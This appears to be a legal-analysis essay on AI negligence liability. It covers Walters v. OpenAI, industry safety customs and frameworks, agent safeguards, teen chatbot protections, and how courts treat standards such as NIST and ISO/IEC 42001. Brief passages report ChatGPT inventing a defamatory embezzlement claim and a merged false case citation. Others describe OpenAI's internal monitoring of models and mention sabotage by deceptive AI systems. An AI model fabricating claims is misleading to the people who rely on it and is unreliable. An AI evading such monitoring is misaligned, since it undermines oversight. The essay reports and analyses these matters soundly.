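Another objection is that AI engineers are not licensed, as Hurwitz and Lu point out. Besides being sued, a careless doctor can lose the right to practise, and a careless engineer cannot. Choi replies that licences and ethics codes are neither necessary nor sufficient for the malpractice rule, which courts developed when medicine and law had little prestige and their training and ethics were still unsettled. This history suggests that courts could defer to AI engineers without a licensing system, but the engineers would still lack the discipline that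 a licensing board provides.

Sharma, a legal scholar, wants to create that discipline by requiring AI engineers to obtain licences, follow mandatory standards and answer to tribunals of their peers. Choi hesitates to treat the field as a profession because it is immature, but Sharma wants to organise a profession for that same reason. Sharma also hopes licensed engineers would feel able to refuse an employer's order to release an unsafe product. Engineers now act on behalf of for-profit companies, so a court that deferred to their professional judgement might be deferring to a commercial decision.

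### Walters v. OpenAI

Industry practice has already helped an AI company in court. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial, according to Gibson Dunn, which represented the company.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes how Frederick Riehl, a journalist, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents online, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary with the false claim that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that the claim was untrue.

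To show negligence, Walters had to compare OpenAI's conduct with that of a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience normal in its profession. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters did not rebut this testimony. OpenAI also relied on its warnings to users. The court found that Walters had no evidence of "what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have employed", according to Dori, a technology lawyer. Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew that the chatbot made things up. The court answered that holding OpenAI liable on that basis would be strict liability, not negligence.

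Walters might have done better with evidence about a specific safeguard. For instance, an expert could have testified that OpenAI should have made ChatGPT keep refusing to summarise a document it could not open, and explained how to do that at a reasonable cost. In an ordinary negligence case, *The T.J. Hooper* would make such evidence relevant even if no other company had taken the precaution.

A company can lead its industry and still do too little if the whole industry is lagging. The court did not have to address that problem because Walters offered nothing to suggest that OpenAI's efforts fell short. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, also argues that OpenAI is so dominant that it effectively sets the standard used to judge it. OpenAI will then nearly always meet that standard, while smaller companies with fewer resources may not.

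The ruling is a weak precedent for other AI cases. Other courts do not have to follow it, because it comes from a trial court, and it applies Georgia defamation law. The negligence finding was also only part of one of the three grounds that Inforrm identifies for the ruling. The court also held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had no recoverable damages, since he admitted that the output had not harmed him. Either of these holdings would have been enough for OpenAI to win.

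### Why custom is weaker evidence in AI

Companies that expect to be sued set most of the AI industry's customs. A company that adopts an expensive safeguard gives plaintiffs evidence to use against its rivals, and against itself if it later drops the safeguard. Because there are only a few leading firms, each may prefer to wait for the others to act first, and a useful safeguard could remain rare even if the firms never agreed to withhold it.

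Secrecy also makes industry customs harder to learn about and to prove. Landlords in 1976 could learn about safety glass from public bulletins and local builders, but Sharma describes AI companies as withholding information about how their systems work. A start-up may truthfully say it did not know how larger companies monitor dangerous conversations. An injured person may struggle to prove that a custom exists without access to several companies' internal records.

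Competition can make an industry's common practice less careful. Sharma gives the example of 2020, when developers rushed to build AI tools for Covid-19. They produced hundreds within months, and some took a tool from design to deployment in four weeks. Researchers later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for real patients, though some were already in use. A court that compared one of these developers only with the others might have seen nothing unusual. It would have needed to consider other evidence too, such as established methods for testing medical products.

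Choi adds that leading AI researchers have publicly warned that AI could threaten human existence, and questions whether courts should trust a field to govern itself when many of its most prominent members think it cannot.

### The case for deferring to custom

Companies know things about safeguards that a jury does not, such as what human reviewers cost and how often a filter blocks harmless requests. A jury sees one injured person and one missing safeguard, and may give too little weight to the many users the safeguard would have inconvenienced. It also knows that the accident happened. A practice that many companies adopted beforehand was at least chosen without that hindsight.

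Solomon, a legal scholar, draws on psychology to question whether juries are as good at identifying social norms as lawyers usually assume. He proposes that courts use custom, statutes and the market to presume that a defendant's conduct was reasonable or unreasonable. An AI company that followed a common practice would then be presumed to have acted reasonably, but an injured person could still try to prove that the practice was careless, as *The T.J. Hooper* allows. The presumption would also give companies a clearer idea of what to do.

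Such a presumption makes most sense where the people at risk can bargain over safety. A bank buying an AI system can demand better filters and pay for them, so common practice in that market should partly reflect what customers think the protection is worth. A child using a free companion chatbot cannot bargain this way, and neither could Walters, who was not using ChatGPT himself. In such cases, common practice may mostly reflect what suits the companies. The presumption also requires a reasonably well-defined practice, so a court would first have to establish which safeguards AI companies use.

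## Which safeguards AI companies now use

Most public evidence about AI safeguards comes from documents companies write about themselves. Researchers have compared these documents for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as filling in forms or editing files with little human involvement. The evidence on consumer chatbots is mainly company announcements and press reports.

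### Frontier models

Leading developers publish frontier safety policies, in which they state what dangerous abilities they will test a model for and what they will do if they find them. For example, a developer might promise to strengthen its protections against misuse before releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of the 12 companies that had published one by December 2025.

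All 12 companies promise measures to prevent misuse of a released model. Eleven promise to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Nine say when they will test their models, and nine say what would make them stop a release. Eight say what would make them stop developing a model. Only seven commit to tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities, though weaker tests could miss a danger.

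METR got these figures by reading the policies, so they count promises, which may not have led to working safeguards. The figures also leave out developers with no policy. Twenty companies had agreed to publish a policy under commitments that began at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

METR counts both Meta and Cohere as promising measures against misuse, but their policies cover very different harms. Meta's is about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. A lawyer could use METR's comparison to argue that frontier developers normally have some protection against misuse, but not that they customarily use any particular filter.

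Some of the figures are probably out of date. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but its *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported on a review that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. METR had credited eight of the 12 companies with such a commitment, including these four. If all four had dropped it, only four companies would still have one.

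Counting promises also misses what companies do in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It took these steps after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities.

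OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had missed some cases in which models used tools. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests a serious security breach and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A court could use a figure like this to estimate the burden in the Hand formula, although another company's costs might be quite different.

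### When a competitor uses weaker safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, allows the company to change its safeguards in response to a competitor. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it can adjust the safeguards it requires for those abilities, on three conditions:

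- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause appears to still be in force. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but was still using it on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability. Soon after OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and quoted a one-sentence version that left out the three conditions.

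There is a cost-benefit argument for the clause. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 billion and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if no other company offered a model with the same dangerous ability. If a rival then releases an unprotected model and four-fifths of the attackers switch to it, the safeguard prevents only $2 billion of harm. That is less than the safeguard costs, so it no longer passes the Hand formula, even though the total danger has not fallen.

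But a clause like this also lets companies lower their safeguards toward those of the least careful company. Suppose filters at companies A and B stop 95% and 90% of dangerous requests, and then company C releases a similar model with a filter that stops 60%. If A and B both had OpenAI's clause, they could weaken their filters until they stopped just over 60%. A court that later looked at industry custom would find all three companies at about the same level and might treat that level as normal. The first condition should prevent this if the weaker filters would meaningfully increase the overall risk, but each company would make that judgement about its own filter.

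Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not use the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards for a dangerous model are sufficient. Among other factors, the committee considers the existing risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The three conditions don't apply to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could affect the result without a public announcement.

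Anthropic's policy includes recommendations for the whole industry. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes one that covers AI systems with a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and deceive people: developers should have a strong argument that these systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. An injured person could cite this as a leading developer's view of what care requires. It would be weaker evidence of custom, because a recommendation does not show that other companies follow it.

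### AI agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of agents. It covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to be able to act with limited supervision, be open to the public, need no programming skill, and be popular or come from a prominent company. The sample consists of 12 chat products, five agents that operate a web browser or device, and 13 business platforms. The index therefore provides little information about small companies or about agents built only for one field, such as law.

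The AI Agent Index records 45 facts about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Its researchers used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. According to the Index's *Further Details*, 23% replied, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

Eight of the 45 facts concerned safety, so the 30 agents had 240 safety entries in total. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. The missing share was largest for business platforms, at 66%, and smallest for chat products, at 44%. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had public information on all eight safety facts. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it on one.

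Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way for users to pause or stop them. Four others had none, though they work autonomously. Nine agents had documented sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment so that its mistakes do less damage. Seven had documented defences against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. The researchers found no documented protections against harmful actions for nine agents.

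Developers published even less about testing. They disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents. Four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Such evaluations matter because an agent can be dangerous even if its model did well in tests as a chatbot. An agent that misreads a request might delete files or spend money instead of just giving a bad answer.

Agents that do similar work can have different safeguards. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying for an order. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, works on its own once the user gives it a task. If an agent like Comet bought the wrong thing, the user could point to ChatGPT Agent as evidence that an approval step was feasible. Perplexity could reply that constant approval requests would defeat the purpose of an agent, but that argument is weaker for payments than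 for routine clicks.

On business platforms, the safeguards also depend on the customer. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, but a customer can set up agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval. HubSpot's documents therefore would not show which safeguards a particular company had chosen.

### Chatbots for teenagers

OpenAI's measures for teenagers matter because so many teenagers use ChatGPT. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which ChatGPT was by far the most popular AI chatbot among American teenagers, and nearly a third of them used some chatbot every day.

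OpenAI introduced these measures in stages, while families were suing it over the deaths of young people:

- September 2025: OpenAI published its parental controls, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company web pages. Parents can switch off features such as memory and receive a notification when the system detects that their child is in acute distress.
- August 2026: OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens. Teenagers get a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and they or their parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. OpenAI also said it had improved the protections that stop ChatGPT from expressing personal feelings towards a user, and that it would soon add alerts to parents about eating disorders.
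- October 2026: OpenAI announced that it would limit practical information about weapons for under-18s, as Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported. It also promised to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

ChatGPT for Teens applies automatically to anyone who gives an age under 18 when signing up. Because children can lie about their age, OpenAI also uses AI to estimate it, and applies the protections to anyone it suspects is under 18, whatever age they gave. Estimating age is less intrusive than demanding identity documents, but it will miss some children and restrict some adults. Both kinds of error matter when comparing the safeguard's benefits and harms, and OpenAI's announcement, as ABC7 San Francisco reported it, gave no error rate.

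OpenAI's record shows that age estimation is feasible for a very large service, but not that most chatbot companies use it, just as one careful landlord would not have established a custom in *Trimarco*. A court could also learn little from it about companion chatbots. OpenAI is trying to stop ChatGPT from expressing personal feelings to teenagers, while a companion service may be selling exactly that. A safeguard that takes little away from ChatGPT could remove much of a companion chatbot's appeal, though the companion chatbot might also be more dangerous to a child.

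### How common each safeguard is

In the table below, "near-universal" means at least 90% of the companies or products in a survey, "common" means at least half, and "rare" means less than a fifth. "Unclear" means the evidence is too weak or too old to support any of these labels.

| Deployment | Safeguard | Evidence | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Measures against misuse after release | Promised in 12 of 12 published policies | Near-universal |
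| Frontier models | Protection of model weights | Promised in 11 of 12 | Near-universal |
| Frontier models | Stated times for testing | Promised in 9 of 12 | Common |
| Frontier models | Conditions for halting development | Promised in 8 of 12, but some companies may have dropped them | Unclear |
| Agents | Way to pause or stop the agent | Documented for 20 of 30 products | Common |
| Agents | Programme for reporting security flaws | Documented for 18 of 30 | Common |
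| Agents | Published safety evaluation of the agent itself | Found for 4 of 30 | Rare |
| Agents | Sandboxing | Documented for 9 of 30 | Unclear |
| Agents | Safety testing by outsiders | Documented for 3 of 30 | Unclear |
| Consumer chatbots | Parental controls | OpenAI, since September 2025 | Unclear |
| Consumer chatbots | Age estimation | OpenAI, by August 2026 | Unclear |
| Consumer chatbots | Break reminders for teenagers | OpenAI, August 2026 | Unclear |

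The labels for frontier models apply only to companies with a published policy. Outside testing of agents gets no label because a company can hire testers without telling anyone, so more products may have been tested than the three the researchers found. They found published evaluations for more products than that, and are unlikely to have missed many, since anyone can look them up.

### What surveys leave out

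A company can announce a safeguard that works badly. Less than two months after OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested it and called it an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the chatbot failed in five key areas. A survey that only counted features would have credited OpenAI with every feature it announced. The test is more useful to a court than the list of features, although OpenAI could still dispute how Common Sense Media chose its tests and what it counted as failure.

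Surveys can also miss safeguards that companies keep private, which some do for good reason, since details of a filter can help people get around it. Staufer and colleagues therefore wrote "none found" where they had found no information, and "none" only where they had confirmed that something was absent. They found a published safety framework for only one of the five agents from Chinese companies, but warned that the others might have frameworks that weren't published. These figures don't prove that most agents lack a safeguard.

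People who rate companies also have to decide what counts as safe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, publishes one such rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, a panel of experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with a score of 2.66, or C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

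The choice of areas has a large effect on these grades. In existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival, no company did better than D+ and six of the nine failed. In information sharing, the best grade was B+ and no company failed. On the institute's scale, a B+ is worth 3.3 points and a D+ 1.3. A company with those two grades would average 2.3, or C+, if the areas counted equally, and 1.8, which is close to C-, if existential safety counted three times as much.

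An institute worried about human extinction has good reason to grade companies on existential safety, but that grade would be nearly irrelevant in a court case about a chatbot that gave someone dangerous medical advice. The grade for current harms would be more relevant, but it too describes a company in general, and eWeek notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. A court would still need evidence about the particular product and the missing safeguard.

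### Companies as judges of their own safeguards

Frontier developers usually decide for themselves which abilities are dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and whether those safeguards are good enough. Singhal objects that meeting these standards shows only that a model stays within its developer's own limits. An international guide to safety standards defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, based on society's values. By that definition, a company could follow its policy and still expose the public to too much risk. Singhal accepts that company safeguards can reduce real harm, for example by restricting a model's access to dangerous tools.

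Two OpenAI documents set very different thresholds for the harms they cover. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. An accident that killed 100 people would meet the second threshold but fall well short of the first. OpenAI says it has other safeguards for smaller harms. Under both documents, OpenAI itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

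The companies mainly argue that nobody yet knows enough to write fixed rules. Microsoft, quoted by METR, says it describes its thresholds in words to stay flexible while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. A fixed test score might become meaningless within months as models and testing methods change. Developers also know more than outsiders about what their models can do. OpenAI adds that it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

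OpenAI's handling of Astra gives this argument some support. The company put its own model in the most dangerous category, although the extra security was expensive and delayed its research. A company that always judged itself leniently would have avoided that. However, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and let OpenAI write that standard itself.

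OpenAI's framework gives outside experts a limited role in checking its decisions. Other organisations test OpenAI's safeguards only if the company decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group does not have to ask independent experts for their opinions, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions.

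People outside the company may not know who is doing the assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. If outsiders can't establish whether a safety team exists, they will struggle to judge how well it works.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risks are under control, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework for it. A safety case would give a regulator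 or court specific claims to check, including why the company thought a particular safeguard was unnecessary. Because the company would write the safety case itself, its value would depend on whether someone independent could see and challenge the evidence.

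## Technical standards and official guidance

A company that writes its own safety case also chooses what counts as safe enough. Technical standards can provide a baseline from outside the company. These are specifications or guidelines published by standards bodies or government agencies, and companies can ignore them unless a law or contract requires them to comply.

A performance standard sets a measurable result the system must reach, such as a chatbot responding safely in at least 98% of a fixed set of test conversations about self-harm. A process standard covers how an organisation should manage risk. It might require the company to put someone in charge of self-harm risks, test for them and keep records, without setting a pass mark. The main AI standards and guidance documents are closer to process standards, so a company can follow all of them and still release a dangerous chatbot.

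### The NIST framework and its companions

The best-known American document is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the agency released in January 2023 after public consultation on several drafts. Following it is voluntary. It groups a company's work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible for risk.
- Map: work out how people will use the system and whom it could harm.
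- Measure: test for those risks and track them.
- Manage: decide which risks to act on, and act.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) quotes a provision of the framework, Govern 1.3, under which an organisation decides how much risk management it needs based on its own risk tolerance. Two companies could therefore both follow the framework even if one tolerates a chatbot that mishandles one self-harm conversation in ten and the other tolerates only one in a thousand.

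NIST has added a playbook and several specialised documents. The Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, covers risks specific to systems that produce text, images and other content. One of its suggested actions is to have a plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk. A profile for critical infrastructure was only a concept note in April 2026.

NIST took public comments until January 2026 on a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI priorities to its general cybersecurity framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a benchmark, even though it is voluntary.

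Guidance on what to do after an incident is less developed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. For example, NIST has yet to clarify what the maker of a companion app and the company that supplies its model should each do after a dangerous conversation.

In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of the framework for public comment and renamed it the SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that US agencies now also apply to everyday AI. The draft keeps the four functions. Version 1.0 is still the only finished version.

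Safety research is only one reason NIST is revising its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). According to a notice in the online edition, the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If a later version omits a risk, a court should therefore be slow to infer that experts no longer consider it serious.

The OCC, a US bank regulator, wrote a framework for its examiners to use when evaluating how banks use AI (OCC, 2026). It covers human oversight, testing, performance monitoring and outside suppliers. No equivalent examiner checks whether a companion chatbot company follows NIST's framework.

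### ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI EN 304 223

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to manage its AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. Hurwitz and Lu compare the standard to ISO 27001, a similar standard for information security.

A certificate is better evidence that a process exists than a company's own word. But the standard does not measure the safety of any particular system. An auditor could confirm that managers review the chatbot's self-harm test results every three months, and the auditor would not have to decide whether those results are good enough. Hurwitz and Lu expect lawsuits over compliance to involve long arguments about internal records and how experts interpret them.

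ETSI EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, is narrower. It sets baseline security requirements for AI. Because it concerns how companies secure their systems, it too is closer to a process standard than a performance standard. It matters when someone tampers with a model or steals users' conversations, but a self-harm conversation usually involves no attacker.

### One risk under each document

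Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot to teenagers. In the company's tests, the chatbot responds unsafely in 8% of conversations about self-harm, and managers have decided to tolerate up to 10%.

| Document | What the company should have | What following it would not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Someone responsible for the risk, tests, and a recorded decision | That 8% is low enough |
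| NIST Generative AI Profile | A plan for halting the chatbot if the risk is unacceptable | That 8% would trigger the plan |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system that an auditor can certify | That the chatbot responds safely or that staff act in time |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Protection against attackers | That an ordinary user gets a safe response |

A performance standard that allowed no more than 2% unsafe responses would keep this chatbot off the market until the company improved it. But a chatbot could pass a test made of short conversations and still give unsafe responses to a teenager who had been talking to it for hours. The field also lacks mature tests that such a standard could use. Hurwitz and Lu observe that much of the current work on testing appears in developers' own reports on their models, not in documents that a wider group has agreed on.

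Process standards are still useful. A company that never tested for self-harm would not know about the 8%, and it could not show a court why it thought the chatbot was safe. But paperwork can replace the safety work. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry had allowed people to overlook serious safety problems before the Fukushima disaster.

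### What 107 court cases show

To learn how courts use standards, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near words about liability. They read the results and kept 107 American cases in which a standard had a real bearing on the decision. The cases involve products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets.

They then gave ChatGPT their summaries of the cases and an outline of their analysis. ChatGPT looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the two parts of the article that describe the survey and apply it to AI, which they then revised. They also asked ChatGPT whether it was making anything up and told it to look for false citations.

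These checks missed at least one error. A footnote in the published article combines the names of two unrelated cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana Companies* from Pennsylvania and *Church Insurance v. Trippe* from a federal court in New York. A lawyer should check any case in the survey before relying on it.

The survey's main finding is that compliance is almost never conclusive and noncompliance is rarely sufficient. This finding is more reliable than the individual citations because it agrees with older legal authority. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, for instance, a product can be defective even if it complies with a safety regulation.

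A safety requirement can carry more legal force when it is a condition of a government permit. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), the court treated an electrical safety code and the company's internal standards only as evidence of whether the company had taken due care. But the company's failure to meet a permit condition helped to establish negligence per se, the rule that breaking certain safety laws counts as breach of duty without further argument. If a chatbot company breached a licence condition about self-harm, that could have a similar effect, but failing to follow NIST's framework would not have that effect merely because the company had chosen to adopt it.

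Hurwitz and Lu found that when courts gave substantial weight to compliance with a standard, it was often because the plaintiff had no concrete alternative design or other evidence that the product was unreasonably dangerous. Plaintiffs did better when they showed that the standard was inadequate or did not address the risk that injured them. A family suing the hypothetical chatbot company could accept that its ISO certificate was genuine but argue that the certified process never covered how the chatbot should respond when a teenager mentioned suicide.

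The survey also leaves out cases without a reported decision. If a company settles because it has plainly broken a well-known standard, no judge rules on the standard's importance. The 107 cases may therefore understate how much standards influence companies and their lawyers. Early AI cases could have the same problem. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot, reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule.

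### Seven questions about a standard

Hurwitz and Lu turn the cases into a checklist for predicting how a court will treat a standard:

1. What is the legal claim? A standard may matter in a negligence claim but be inadmissible in a design-defect claim.
2. What is the standard supposed to prove? It might show that a safeguard was feasible, that a company knew about a danger, or that its advertising was false. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), experts could testify that a company had promoted its products as meeting a standard without testing them.
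3. Where did the standard come from? A court in Georgia trusted ISO standards partly because of how ISO develops them. In a Wisconsin case, the evidence raised doubts about whether the committee behind a standard represented a broad cross-section of the field.
4. Does it apply to this company and this risk? Some courts have refused to use workplace-safety rules against manufacturers because the rules govern employers.
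5. Does the date matter? A standard published after an accident may show that a safer design was feasible, but it is weaker evidence of what people knew beforehand.
6. Is the real dispute about whether an expert's method is reliable?
7. Does the standard have a legal effect beyond being evidence? A statute may presume that a compliant product is safe, or federal law may displace a state claim.

The fourth question will be especially difficult for AI because one company may train the model, another may build the app, and a school or clinic may offer it to users. A standard for testing models could support a claim against the developer but be little help in deciding whether the school should have supervised its pupils. Companies could also use this division of work to blame each other.

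The checklist does not weight the answers, so it can't predict who will win. Its main use is to prevent the common mistake of arguing about whether a standard is "voluntary" before establishing what the standard is supposed to prove.

### Four families of AI standards

Hurwitz and Lu expect litigants to rely on four kinds of AI standard, and they use the word broadly enough to include company policies and informal norms:

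- Process and management standards, such as the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. These can help show whether a company had a sensible way of finding and reducing risks.
- Technical performance and testing standards, such as benchmarks and methods for testing a system's security. A test of how often a chatbot encourages self-harm would belong here.
- Deployment and operational standards, which cover age checks, monitoring, user reports and human review. These are likely to matter most in negligence claims because they describe precautions a company could have taken.
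- Labelling and marketing standards, which limit what a company can claim about its product. If a company advertises a companion chatbot as a source of emotional support, it becomes harder to argue that nobody could have expected users to confide in it during a crisis.

The second and third families are the most useful for setting a baseline because they can identify a particular missing safeguard, but they are less developed. The best-known finished documents belong to the first family, so courts may be tempted to use a management standard to answer a question about a filter.

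### When a jury cannot hear about compliance

*Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023) bars evidence of compliance with standards from design-defect trials in Pennsylvania. The court treats these claims as strict liability, so a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful, and its efforts to follow a standard are irrelevant.

The court also considered a standards body's opinion of the product irrelevant to the risk-utility test. Pennsylvania has not adopted the *Restatement (Third)*, which gives reasonableness a larger role in design cases.

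This reasoning is debatable for a performance standard, because a helmet's passing an impact test is evidence about the helmet itself. The reasoning is much stronger for a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, because the certificate describes the company's management and not the chatbot's responses. Even a court that admitted crash-test results could reasonably exclude the certificate from a design-defect trial, though it would still be relevant to a negligence claim.

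Courts elsewhere often take a middle position. *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), from California, allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would cost, but not as proof that the manufacturer had been careful. *Church Insurance v. Trippe* (2005) treated industry standards as largely irrelevant when a product left the factory different from its intended design, but as potentially helpful to a jury deciding whether the design itself was reasonably safe.

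If a court excludes the evidence, jurors may have to judge an unfamiliar technology without knowing what engineers consider achievable. But jurors who see it may give an official-looking document more authority than it deserves. A judge can reduce that risk by telling them that compliance is only one factor, although they may not follow the instruction.

### Standards and expert witnesses

A standard usually reaches the jury through an expert, who explains what it requires and whether the company met it. Under federal evidence rules, a judge can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable, so the two sides often argue about whether the expert chose a suitable standard and applied it properly before they argue about whether the company was careless. Hurwitz and Lu consider this the most surprising result of their survey.

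A standard has to be relevant and applied to the case, not just named. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond Corporation* (2001), the judge excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards in a report but never applied them. In *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics* (2015), the judge rejected an expert's use of workplace-safety rules because nothing showed that they reflected the standard for manufacturers. The judge accepted the same expert's analysis under a mechanical engineering standard.

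Experts can also testify without citing a standard. Courts often treat the omission as a reason for the jury to give the testimony less weight rather than a reason to exclude it. When no standard covers the product, some courts have let experts use the closest one if they explain why it fits. This will matter for AI, where an expert may have to borrow standards from cybersecurity or general software safety.

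X-ray photographs raised a similar problem in the 1890s. Doctors feared that jurors would be swayed by images whose limits they did not understand. By 1897, courts had begun admitting the photographs, and they came to require experts to explain them. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter court in the same way, first helping jurors understand the technology and only later influencing what the law requires.

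In the hypothetical chatbot case, the family's expert would need to do more than say that the company ignored NIST's guidance. The expert could describe a recognised way of testing self-harm conversations, show that it suits a companion chatbot for teenagers, and explain how it would have revealed the failure. The expert would also need to identify a safeguard that would probably have prevented the injury. Mark Walters offered no comparable evidence against OpenAI, which is partly why the court ruled against him on negligence.

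### Whether voluntary frameworks already have legal force

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through negligence law. They start from *The T.J. Hooper*, which allows a court to require reasonable precautions that most of an industry has not adopted. They expect courts to regard NIST's recommendations as reasonable because the agency has a reputation for even-handedness and consulted widely. AI companies have also publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks, and in 2023 some made voluntary commitments to the White House that mentioned the NIST framework.

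Kierans and colleagues apply this argument to the halting plan in the Generative AI Profile. They conclude that many AI companies already seem to be breaching at least one duty of care, because many leading developers did not appear to have such a plan. On this view, a company without a plan would have to pay for any harm caused by not having one.

*The T.J. Hooper* does not support that much. Judge Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a working radio was cheap and would have led the tugs to take the barges to shelter, not because an agency had recommended radios. An injured person would still have to show that a halting plan was worth its cost and would have prevented the injury. For example, if a chatbot encouraged a teenager's self-harm but its developer had no reason to consider the overall risk unacceptable, the developer would never have used the plan.

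The companies also promised too little to support the argument. The White House commitments named the NIST framework as an example of a forum for developing and adopting shared standards, which is different from promising to follow each of its suggestions. NIST lets organisations apply the framework "as best suits their needs". Kierans and colleagues fairly reply that frontier developers have the money and the risks to justify applying most of it. But they admit that NIST provides no clear template for governing frontier AI development, which would make it harder for a court to identify what a company had failed to do.

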